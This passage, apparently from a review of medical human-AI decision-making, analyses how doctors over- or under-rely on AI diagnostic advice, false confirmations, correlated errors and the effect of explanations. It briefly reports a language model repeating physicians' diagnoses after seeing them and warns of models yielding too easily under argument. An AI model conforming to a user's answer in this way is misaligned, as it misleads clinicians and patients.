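
| | Non-experts | Experts | All |
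|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Wrong judgments kept when the AI was right | 113 of 183 (62%) | 41 of 57 (72%) | 154 of 240 (64%) |
| Right judgments given up when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

These rates resemble the pooled rates from the six simulations, but here the endoscopists clearly should have deferred to the AI more often. The AI was right in 85% of cases and in 240 of the 310 disagreements. Copying it every time would have raised accuracy from 74% to 85%. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have led to about 16% more correct assessments, but that figure leaves out the 55 cases in which an endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong, which reduce the net gain to about 11 percentage points.

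Experts kept more of their wrong judgments than non-experts did, as Yaniv's finding about knowledge would predict, but a gap this size could easily be due to chance. Roser and colleagues' claim that experts were more averse to the AI is based on a different comparison, which depends on only 11 cases in which someone dropped a correct judgment that matched the AI's. Watching the video a second time could explain some of those changes just as well as aversion. It is also unclear who counted as an expert, because the paper reports four experts and 18 non-experts, but its counts fit six and 16, with 47 videos per person.

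When Roser and colleagues interviewed the endoscopists, many could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Marks that stayed on the screen continuously for more than three seconds accounted for 82% of the successful corrections. A steady mark may be more persuasive than a flickering one, but the AI may have produced steadier marks on lesions that were easier to recognize.

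### Giving advice too little weight

A doctor can also reject advice in part. Agarwal and colleagues measured this with 227 radiologists, who estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. In the August 2026 version of their paper, the AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing these predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

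Some of the radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, either at least two weeks apart or with the AI always second. Agarwal and colleagues used these pairs to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model works with odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

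The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own assessment (*d*). The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect". For example, if a radiologist working alone puts the chance of disease at 30% and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by eight, an ideal reasoner would raise the probability to 77%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to 45%.

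Distrust does not explain this very well. Before they began, the radiologists learned how the AI had performed against other radiologists and saw its output for 50 example patients. In a survey afterward, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate.

The AI sometimes made the radiologists worse because they treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. A radiologist who has already allowed for a faint shadow may count it again when the AI, responding to the same shadow, reports a moderate probability of disease. For AI predictions between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although the model implies that they should have lowered them. Their other mistake, underweighting the AI's prediction, does not explain the harm. If people give their own evidence the right weight and move too little in the right direction, advice can only help them, though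 less than it should.

In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring this overlap would have moved an otherwise ideal reasoner in the wrong direction, and the AI did make radiologists less accurate in those cases. Simply persuading radiologists to give the AI more weight could therefore backfire, because their assessments would move further in the wrong direction as well as the right one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

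The experiment is a limited guide to current practice. It used an academic AI model from 2019 and judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test. The main results held up when Agarwal and colleagues defined the standard for accuracy differently.

### How sure a doctor should be before overriding a machine

In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026), Mahdavi, White and colleagues asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. The average answer was 69% if they had diagnosed coronary artery disease and the AI had not, and 65% if only the AI had found the disease.

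Whether these thresholds are sensible depends on the AI. If the doctor and the machine make independent errors, the earlier formula for disagreements implies that the doctor is more likely to be right only when their justified confidence in the diagnosis exceeds the machine's accuracy on such patients. A threshold of 69% therefore suits a machine that is right 69% of the time. But if a machine with 80% accuracy disagrees with a cardiologist who is justifiably 69% sure, the cardiologist has only a 36% chance of being right.

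The survey did not say how accurate the imagined AI was, so the cardiologists' answers are not necessarily mistakes. Cardiologists with more confidence in AI tools also set a higher threshold, by about 8 percentage points for each step on a five-point scale (p = 0.02). This follows from the rule, since a doctor who believes the machine is more accurate should need a stronger reason to override it, though Mahdavi and colleagues call it paradoxical. The relationship was weaker and not statistically significant when the AI was the one that had found the disease.

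The cardiologists' average confidence threshold was slightly lower for dismissing a warning than for dismissing an all-clear. This is surprising if missing heart disease is worse than a false alarm, because a doctor should then need more confidence to dismiss a warning. Some of the cardiologists worried about unnecessary treatment, which may be part of the reason, but the gap is small and may mean little.

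The cardiologists' most common response to disagreement was to order more tests, and many would consult a colleague or go through the patient's records again. Most experiments do not offer these options. A doctor who keeps a wrong diagnosis in an experiment counts as having rejected the machine's advice, but in a clinic the same doctor might keep the diagnosis provisionally and order a scan that corrects it. The experiments may therefore overstate the harm from both disuse and deference. Extra tests also cost money and can harm patients.

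### Which error is larger

The Barrett's study and most of the six simulations suggest that doctors' main problem is ignoring good advice. Other experiments suggest that it is following bad advice. In Dratsch's study, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for only about a fifth of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, and Taib's readers missed many cancers that they had found without the AI. These results conflict less directly than they seem to.

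One difference between the studies is when doctors saw the advice. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion along with the mammogram, so they had no recorded judgment to defend, and researchers could not count the errors they would have made without it. All six of Cabitza's simulations asked for a judgment first, so doctors could anchor on their own judgment and researchers could detect it. But order alone does not explain the results, since doctors who judged first accepted most of the contrary advice in the ear disease experiment and very little of it in Fogliato's.

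The tasks also differ in how much a doctor must change to accept the advice. A radiologist who moves a mammogram from "harmless" to "probably harmless" makes a small revision, while an orthopedist who accepts that a bone is broken has to reverse a diagnosis. Doctors may resist a reversal more, as Yaniv's students resisted advice far from their own opinions. But the orthopedists were the most willing to yield of all Cabitza's groups, so this can be only part of the explanation.

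Researchers also choose how often the machine is wrong, and that choice affects which error is more common. The next table shows this for two hypothetical doctors who are each right in 77% of cases when working alone. The firm doctor gives up 18% of right judgments after wrong advice and keeps 67% of wrong judgments after right advice. Both rates come from the pooled simulations. The yielding doctor accepts 80% of the machine's contrary answers, whether they are right or wrong. The counts are per 1,000 cases and assume that the doctor's errors are independent of the machine's.

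| Doctor | Machine's accuracy | Right judgments given up | Wrong judgments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 80% | 28 | 123 |
| Firm | 95% | 7 | 146 |
| Yielding | 80% | 123 | 37 |
| Yielding | 95% | 31 | 44 |

With the less accurate machine, each doctor's main error depends on how readily they yield to advice. With the more accurate one, wrong advice is so rare that even the doctor who nearly always yields keeps wrong judgments more often than they give up right ones. An experimenter who plants errors in 30% of the advice will therefore find more harmful deference than occurs in a hospital whose system is wrong in 5% of cases, unless the hospital's doctors become much less watchful.

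The choice of measure can also reverse which error appears to be the larger problem, following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. The one-fifth figure from Dratsch's study covers only cases where the advice was wrong, so it could not have shown that rejecting correct advice was the larger problem. Cabitza's bias scores describe how doctors responded to each kind of conflict but not how often each kind arose. A fair comparison needs both, and an estimate of how much harm each error does. The published counts from the Barrett's study, for example, do not separate missed cancers from false alarms.

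When doctors commit to a judgment first and the machine is at least as accurate as they are, the wrong judgments they keep usually outnumber the right ones they give up. The evidence fits this claim better than the broader one Cabitza and colleagues make. The X-ray and ear disease experiments show that doctors who judge first can also be quite willing to change their minds. Rejected advice may be less common when doctors see the machine's answer from the start, but it is also harder to detect.

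### Why a better machine makes rejection more costly

Rejecting the machine's advice is a mistake only if the machine was right, and a more accurate machine is right in a larger share of its disagreements with the doctor. Suppose the doctor who is right in 77% of cases rejects the machine's advice 100 times, with no ability to tell good advice from bad. If the machine is 70% accurate, the doctor keeps 59 right diagnoses and 41 wrong ones, a net gain of 18. At 80% accuracy, there is a small net loss. At 95%, the doctor keeps only 15 right diagnoses and 85 wrong ones, a net loss of 70.

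The more accurate machine also disagrees with the doctor less often, in about 26% of cases instead of 34%, which offsets some of the loss. Even so, a doctor who ignored all the advice would be 18 percentage points less accurate than one who copied the 95% machine, but only 3 points less accurate than one who copied the 80% machine. Habits that did little damage with an older system can therefore do much more after an upgrade. A cardiologist who is 69% sure and overrides a machine with 95% accuracy will be right only about one time in ten.

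These are averages, and a doctor with good evidence about a particular patient can still be right to override an excellent machine. It also matters how often the machine is right when it gives a particular kind of answer. In the UK breast screening study, the AI system or the first reader flagged about eleven women without cancer for every woman with it, so an arbiter who dismissed a flag at random would have missed a cancer about one time in twelve. If better software halved the number of false flags and found the same cancers, the risk for each dismissed flag would nearly double, to about two in thirteen.

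## When the machine agrees with a doctor who is wrong

In a false confirmation, the machine agrees with the doctor's mistake, so the doctor gets no warning from it. A doctor who follows wrong advice or rejects right advice has at least seen that the machine's answer differed from their own. A reviewer who checks only disagreements will miss every false confirmation.

Even without a machine, doctors often settle on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives, a mistake called "premature closure." Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, cite research that ranks it as the most common fault of judgment behind medical errors. A machine that agrees with a wrong diagnosis gives the doctor one more reason to stop considering alternatives.

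The machine does not cause the doctor's mistake in these cases, so it adds harm only if someone might otherwise have caught the mistake. The patient loses that chance of correction if the doctor was unsure and would have asked a colleague, or if the hospital has replaced a second human reader with the machine.

### How often agreement is wrong

Consider again a doctor who is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases and a machine that is right in 80%. If their errors are independent, they agree in 62 of every 100 cases, and 6 of those 62 agreements (9.7%) are wrong. The share rises if they tend to make the same mistakes:

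| Both wrong, per 100 cases | Both right | Agreements | Agreements that are wrong | Doctor's errors that the machine confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (independent errors) | 56 | 62 | 9.7% | 20% |
| 8 | 58 | 66 | 12.1% | 27% |
| 15 | 65 | 80 | 18.8% | 50% |

Even in the last row, the doctor is more likely to be right when the machine agrees. The doctor alone is right 70% of the time, compared with 81% when the machine agrees. Doctors can therefore reasonably become more confident when a machine agrees with them, provided they do not become too confident.

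How confident a doctor should be after the machine agrees depends on how sure the doctor was before. If a doctor is justifiably 95% sure and a machine that is right 80% of the time independently agrees, the chance of error is about 1%. If the doctor was only 55% sure, it is still about 17%.

### Why doctors and machines make the same mistakes

Many medical AI systems learn from examples that doctors have labeled. If those doctors regularly miss one kind of fracture, the system can learn to classify it as normal. The doctor and the machine also usually examine the same image, so a tumor hidden behind dense tissue may be invisible to both. Neither will have seen many examples of a rare disease.

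*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this overlap from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four of the datasets concern skin lesions or colonoscopies, and the others cover tasks such as spotting fake videos. The researchers took cases in which one person and the AI disagreed, then checked how often a second person, who had seen neither answer, was right. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but only 47% of the time in the reverse case.

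If the AI's errors were unrelated to human errors, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first, because another person had already got those cases right. The AI apparently tended to fail on cases that also misled people. The averages in Berger and colleagues imply that a person and the AI were both wrong in about 10% of cases, and that about 15% of their agreements were wrong. Independent errors would have given about 7% and 12%, though mixing easy and hard tasks could explain some of the difference.

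Agreement is even weaker evidence if the machine has seen the doctor's answer. In the language-model trial by Everett and colleagues, the model was much more likely to list all of a physician's diagnoses if it had received them first. Suppose the machine that is 80% accurate switches to the doctor's answer in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Agreements rise from 62 to 81 per 100 cases, and the share that are wrong rises from 9.7% to 22% (18 of 81). If the machine always repeats the doctor's answer, its agreement provides no evidence, and 30% of agreements are wrong.

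### What doctors do when a machine confirms their mistake

Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), describes an experiment in which 11 physicians assessed ten patients for recurrent ear infections. The physicians thought aloud as they made a diagnosis alone, reconsidered it after seeing an AI's answer, and reconsidered it again after seeing an explanation of that answer. The AI was wrong in 40% of cases by design.

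False confirmations made up 22% of diagnoses according to one chapter of the thesis and 26% according to another. They accounted for about two-thirds of all errors. The physicians accepted the AI's agreement without question, and adding an explanation led them to question the diagnosis in only one of 48 cases. One physician said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning."

The experiment is good evidence that false confirmations go unnoticed, but a poor guide to how often they happen. The AI was wrong about four of the ten patients, so the rate depends on how hard those four were to diagnose. A physician whose diagnosis matches a second opinion should usually keep it, so an unchanged diagnosis isn't necessarily blind trust.

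Rosenbacke uses different names for the four reliance patterns that end in error: "false confirmation" (000, keeping a wrong judgment that the machine supported), "false conflict" (100, following wrong advice), "true conflict" (010, rejecting right advice) and "true confirmation" (110, dropping a right judgment that the machine supported). *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer, sorts oncologists' errors into the same four types.

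Rosenbacke and two colleagues applied this scheme to an experiment in which 109 clinicians diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, with and without AI. In a published comment, they estimated that false confirmations made up 6.6% of cases. They did not count actual false confirmations but multiplied the clinicians' error rate (33.8%) by the AI's (19.6%), which assumes the errors were independent. The thesis gives 6.7% in one place and 9% in another for the same experiment.

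The comment also attributes a decline among the 15 best clinicians to false conflict errors. Their accuracy fell from 87.3% without AI to 77.1% with it. But each clinician had judged only about 14 images without AI, so some of the 15 were probably lucky in that round and would have scored lower in the next one anyway.

In their reply to the comment, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) report that in 3.9% of cases, a clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had supported. They suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused this.

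The clinicians also rated their trust in the explained advice for each image on a ten-point scale. When the AI had agreed with a wrong diagnosis, they changed the diagnosis in 2.3% of high-trust cases (ratings above 8) and 50% of low-trust cases (ratings below 4). They also changed correct diagnoses that the AI had supported more often when trust was low, in 40.5% of cases compared with 0.6% when trust was high. The low-trust images were harder, and the ratings may partly result from the decisions, since someone who has just rejected the advice is unlikely to report trusting it.

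### Shared errors in tumor-cell estimates

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Rosbach and colleagues looked for it in the tumor-cell experiment described earlier, in which participants judged the same images alone and then with an AI model's figures. They expected participants to give a wrong AI figure more weight if it resembled their own wrong estimate, and the ten-second time limit to strengthen this tendency.

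To test the first idea, they selected judgments in which the participant's initial and final estimates were both more than five percentage points from the truth. They then compared cases where the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the initial estimate with cases where it was further away. In the first group, they kept only judgments in which the AI's estimate was also more than five points off and all three estimates were too high or all three were too low.

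| | AI's figure close to initial estimate | AI's figure further away |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on participant's initial estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that false confirmation triggered confirmation bias. The weights are weak evidence for this. When the participant's estimate and the AI's figure are close, it is hard to tell which one the final estimate followed, so the weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17. The difference between 0.60 and 0.43 could easily be due to chance. The selection also removed every case in which a participant saw the AI make the same mistake but still reached a good estimate, and those cases would count most strongly against confirmation bias.

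The difference in confidence is more worrying, because all of these estimates were wrong and participants felt surer of the ones that the AI supported. But the images in the first group may have looked easier. Comparing each participant's confidence in the same image before and after the advice would help rule that out.

To test the effect of time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues measured how far the final estimate remained from the AI's figure. For each additional point between the initial estimate and the AI's figure, the final gap grew by 0.65 points without the time limit and 0.56 points with it. They interpret the smaller increase as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure, the opposite of what they had expected.

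A simpler explanation is that participants may have moved a fixed share of the way toward the AI's figure, about 35% without the time limit and 44% with it. A person who always moves 35% of the way leaves 65% of the gap, whether the two estimates were close or far apart. The time limit would then have increased reliance on the AI in general, not changed how people respond to agreement. The relationship was also about as strong when the final estimate was accurate (0.52) as when it was badly wrong (0.49), so it does not seem specific to shared mistakes.

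### Does agreement need a second human opinion?

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that doctors can accept an AI's second opinion when it agrees with them. They start from disagreements between colleagues, who can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they decide they need more evidence. An AI system, as Kempt and Nagel describe it, gives an answer without such reasons and cannot respond to the doctor's. A doctor who yields to it cannot fully explain the final diagnosis, and one who overrides it has to justify rejecting a system that may be more accurate than they are.

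They compare this to a trusted colleague who gives a dissenting opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it. The doctor in charge could not simply adopt that opinion, because the colleague can no longer defend or take responsibility for it. Their "rule of disagreement" therefore requires a second physician whenever the AI contradicts the first. If the AI agrees, nobody needs to do anything more. In their view, a doctor whose diagnosis matches the second opinion has no reason to suspect a mistake, and is justified in the diagnosis even if it turns out to be wrong.

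Kempt and Nagel also describe the trigger as an AI opinion that deviates "too far" from the doctor's. When the answer is a number, such as a percentage of tumor cells, a sensible rule would depend on whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, not on how far apart they are.

Jongsma and Sand replied in the same journal that the burden of proof is symmetrical. Doctors and machines are both fallible, so a doctor who treats the machine's output as confirmation has to justify that too. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees with the doctor.

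Human second opinions also produce false confirmations, which weakens this reply. Two doctors who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would agree in 58 of 100 cases and be wrong in 9 of those 58, or 15.5%. That is a higher error rate than when the doctor and the 80% machine agree. But a colleague can do more than agree or disagree. Kempt and Nagel themselves note that a second opinion may find too little evidence for any diagnosis, and a program that always answers yes or no cannot report this.

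Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2025), in *AI and XAI second opinion*, argue that the debate depends on how common and how harmful false confirmation is. In the full text, which Rosenbacke reprints in the thesis, they call the rule of disagreement hazardous but consider a second human opinion in every case impractical. They propose that doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer, then ask a colleague if they are uncertain, the stakes are high or the patient requests it, even when the AI agrees. On-screen reminders would warn doctors that the AI can be wrong even when it agrees with them.

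Doctors would also compare the AI's explanation with their own reasons, which could expose some false confirmations. If a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless because its border is even, but the AI's heat map highlights a ruler beside it, the AI's agreement should count for little. The ear infection experiment suggests that doctors rarely make such comparisons without prompting.

The paper estimates that false confirmation would affect between 5% and 30% of decisions in most clinical settings. The upper figure is hard to believe. It comes from multiplying the doctor's and the machine's error rates, so it would require, for example, a doctor who is right half the time and a machine that is right 40% of the time. Even the lowest accuracies in the reviews the paper cites, 53% for physicians and 55% for AI, would give only 21%. The paper accepts that the rule of disagreement is probably sufficient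 if the AI is more than 95% accurate.

Language models weaken one of Kempt and Nagel's premises, because a doctor can ask them for reasons and argue with the answer. But a model that changes its answer too easily when a doctor argues with it will produce more false confirmations.

### What the rules would cost

The next table applies the rules to 100 patients, using doctors who are right 70% of the time and a machine that is right 80% of the time. It assumes that the second doctor makes errors independently of both the first doctor and the machine.

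| Arrangement | Human readings | Right diagnoses, independent errors | Right diagnoses, both wrong in 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor alone | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Second doctor decides disagreements only | 138 or 134 | 83 | 82 |
| Second doctor reads every case, majority decides | 200 | 83 | 82 |
| Second doctor reads every case and has the last word | 200 | 70 | 70 |
| Second doctor reads every case, and discussion settles every challenge to an agreement correctly | 200, plus discussions | 87 | 87 |

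The rule of disagreement produces most of the benefit. If the errors are independent, it adds 38 readings and about 13 correct diagnoses, or roughly three readings per added diagnosis. It leaves about 17 errors, including 6 false confirmations.

Having a second doctor read the other 62 cases changes nothing if the majority decides, because the first doctor and the machine already form a majority. If the second doctor has the last word, the extra readings do harm, because the second doctor would object to about 21 of the 62 agreements, 4 of the 6 wrong ones and 17 of the 56 right ones. Jongsma and Sand's rule therefore helps only if the doctors can work out who is right in more than 80% of those disputes. Even if they always did, it would take about 15 extra readings to help one patient.

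These figures probably overstate how well the second doctor would do. If the first doctor and the machine made the same mistake because the image was misleading, another doctor may make it too. A different kind of evidence, such as another view or a laboratory test, is more likely to reveal a shared mistake than another reading of the same image.

Berger and colleagues also used recorded answers to test what Cabitza's group calls displacement, which is similar to the rule of disagreement except that the second person sees neither earlier answer. In all ten datasets, displacement was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, displacement was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

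Hospitals could reduce the work of reviewing agreements by having a colleague check only those where the doctor was initially unsure. When a machine that is 80% accurate agrees with a doctor who was 55% sure, the colleague would find a wrong diagnosis in at most one of every six cases, compared with at most one in 77 when the doctor was 95% sure. Hospitals would have to use the confidence that doctors recorded before seeing the machine's advice, since its agreement may make them more confident.

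Reminders cost almost nothing but could do harm, though Rosenbacke and colleagues consider that implausible. Right agreements outnumber wrong ones by 56 to 6, so a reminder that makes doctors change their diagnoses does harm unless they change wrong ones at more than nine times the rate of right ones. At the rates in the low-trust melanoma cases, doctors would correct 3 of the 6 wrong diagnoses but abandon 23 of the 56 right ones. A reminder should therefore prompt doctors to check further rather than change their diagnosis.

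In cancer screening, reviewing every agreement would take far more work per missed cancer because so few people have the disease. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, the radiologist misses 20 of them, and the machine independently misses a fifth of those 20. The radiologist and the machine would both clear about 9,000 women, only 4 of them with cancer, so a second radiologist would have to read more than 2,000 mammograms for each missed cancer. If the machine missed half of those 20, the figure would still be about 900.

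Agreement that a woman should return for tests is much rarer than agreement that she need not, and it is more often wrong. Reviewing these cases could spare healthy women a biopsy, and one center in the UK screening study already did so. But if the arbiter wrongly cancels a recall, a woman whose cancer both readers found goes home untreated.

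## What changes how much doctors rely on advice

Hospitals, software makers and courts can all influence how much doctors rely on a machine's second opinion. For example, an explanation beside each answer is meant to help doctors judge the advice, while the threat of a lawsuit changes how risky it is for them to disagree with it. Ideally, an intervention would lead doctors to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, so an experiment has to include both kinds to show whether the intervention works.

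### Heat maps and marks

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues that tested whether doctors who can see why a machine reached its answer notice when the reasons are bad. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

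Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with the AI.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of about 3 points to a gain of 7. At face value, the explanations slightly improved accuracy with both models, as good explanations should, but the effect was far too small to make the biased model safe. Jabbour argues that for explanations to work, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

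Explanations also add little in some experiments where the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, then to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, at low risk of bias.

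In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the improvement was unrelated to their experience. They may have judged the advice better or simply accepted more of it.

The same ambiguity affects an experiment on marked X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) followed up their earlier study of advice labeled as human or AI with *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. This time all the advice was correct, and some physicians also saw marks on the X-ray pointing to the relevant findings. The marks helped physicians in internal and emergency medicine but made no significant difference to radiologists, who presumably could find the abnormalities themselves.

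The statistical model, which covered 222 physicians of both kinds, implies that marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice supposedly came from a person, but only by about 1.3 when it supposedly came from an AI. That difference was not statistically significant. Nobody received wrong advice, so the results can't show whether the marks made physicians better at checking a diagnosis or just more willing to accept one. A mark beside a harmless shadow might persuade a non-specialist to accept a wrong diagnosis just as easily.

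### Explanations in words

Language models can now give reasons in fluent sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model's advice was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and some people also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

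| What accompanied the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, seemingly because they made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was good. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. It would therefore raise average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 42% of cases, and this AI was wrong in only 17%. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could adopt written explanations without noticing that they made each of the AI's errors more dangerous.

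The written explanations rarely described features that were not in the photograph. More often, they cited ambiguous ones. In one case, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited its mismatched halves. The description was accurate, but a person without medical training would struggle to see that it did not show the mole was cancerous.

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to it. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy.

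The physicians' bigger problem was that they didn't use the AI's advice enough. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, but copying the AI every time would have made it right in about 79%. Written explanations helped them least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a bare prediction, though this difference could be due to chance. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better indicator of their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they had no AI.

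Xu and colleagues also classified participants as "deferential" if they answered incorrectly on every case where the advice was wrong. They found more deferential participants among 320 medical students than among the physicians, which suggests that expertise protects against deference. However, the classification partly measures skill. Each physician received wrong advice on only two or three cases. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, even without seeing the AI's answer.

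In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." The results for the public support the claim about beginners. A task that physicians can usually do alone would provide better evidence about experts.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that such explanations also misled people with medical training. In the experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 images with a heat map, a written explanation, both or neither. Written explanations led to overreliance, but combining them with heat maps was the most useful. This may be because a heat map lets a doctor check whether a written claim refers to the right part of the image.

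### Can doctors recognize a bad explanation?

Explanations can reduce wrong deference only if bad advice tends to come with reasons that look bad. In the ECG experiment described earlier, Cabitza's group deliberately included faulty explanations to test whether doctors would notice them. According to *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), the doctors rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was. The researchers told them that "appropriate" included being plausible and correct.

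The doctors rated wrong explanations about as highly as right ones. With only 20 ECGs, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the measured difference was close to zero. Doctors who rated the explanations higher also changed their diagnoses more often after reading them. Most of these changes seem to have been improvements, so the doctors were using some knowledge of the case, but the quality of the explanation apparently did not guide them.

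A bad explanation can also spoil good advice. In *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), 22 master's students in AI solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. Its answer was right for 13 puzzles, but its explanation was irrelevant for six of those. One puzzle asked which word did not belong in a list. The right answer was "flowers", because the other words were names of flowers, but the explanation said the other words were colors.

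Students did significantly worse when a correct answer came with an irrelevant explanation than when it came with a good one. The drop was larger among less accurate students. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two sets of puzzles, so Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students did not realize the explanations were misleading. But students who made errors must have rejected the correct answer, perhaps because the explanation confused them. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so some of the gap may be due to one set being harder.

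These students were not clinicians, but the finding matters for systems that produce an answer and an explanation by separate methods, because one can fail without the other. *Fool Me Once?* also found that explanations harmed performance when their quality did not match that of the advice, for example when a correct diagnosis came with many incorrect statements. A hospital therefore has to test the explanations as well as the diagnoses.

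### Making doctors stop and think

Another approach is to interrupt the doctor's routine. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 members of the public, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These obstacles reduced overreliance more than explanations alone. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

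Doctors may object more strongly because they work under time pressure. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) studied ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark. The hospital's AI system looked for small blood-vessel bulges and bleeding, which are signs of diabetic eye disease. It marked each eye image green, yellow or red according to how many of these signs it found.

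The ophthalmologists spent roughly 15 seconds on each image, but only about 5 seconds if the system had marked all of a patient's images green. Even an ophthalmologist who said the colors did not matter admitted to going quickly through an all-green set. One ophthalmologist recalled a large tumor on an image the system had marked green. The system was not built to find tumors, so a green mark was no reason to stop looking for them.

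Bach and colleagues then built a prototype with three measures against anchoring and showed it to six ophthalmologists:

- **See the case first:** The doctor examines the original images and enters a diagnosis before seeing the AI's marks.
- **Justify the decision:** A doctor who has found an abnormality writes down the reasons, again before seeing the AI's answer.
- **Consider the opposite:** If the doctor has found nothing but the AI has, the prototype displays the AI's marks so that the doctor can reconsider.

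Three of the six ophthalmologists could not imagine these measures making their diagnoses more accurate. The other three expected an improvement but thought the measures would slow them down. Four said that considering the opposite would help most in catching details they had missed. Justifying a decision was less popular, partly because the ophthalmologists already had to describe abnormalities in the patient's record.

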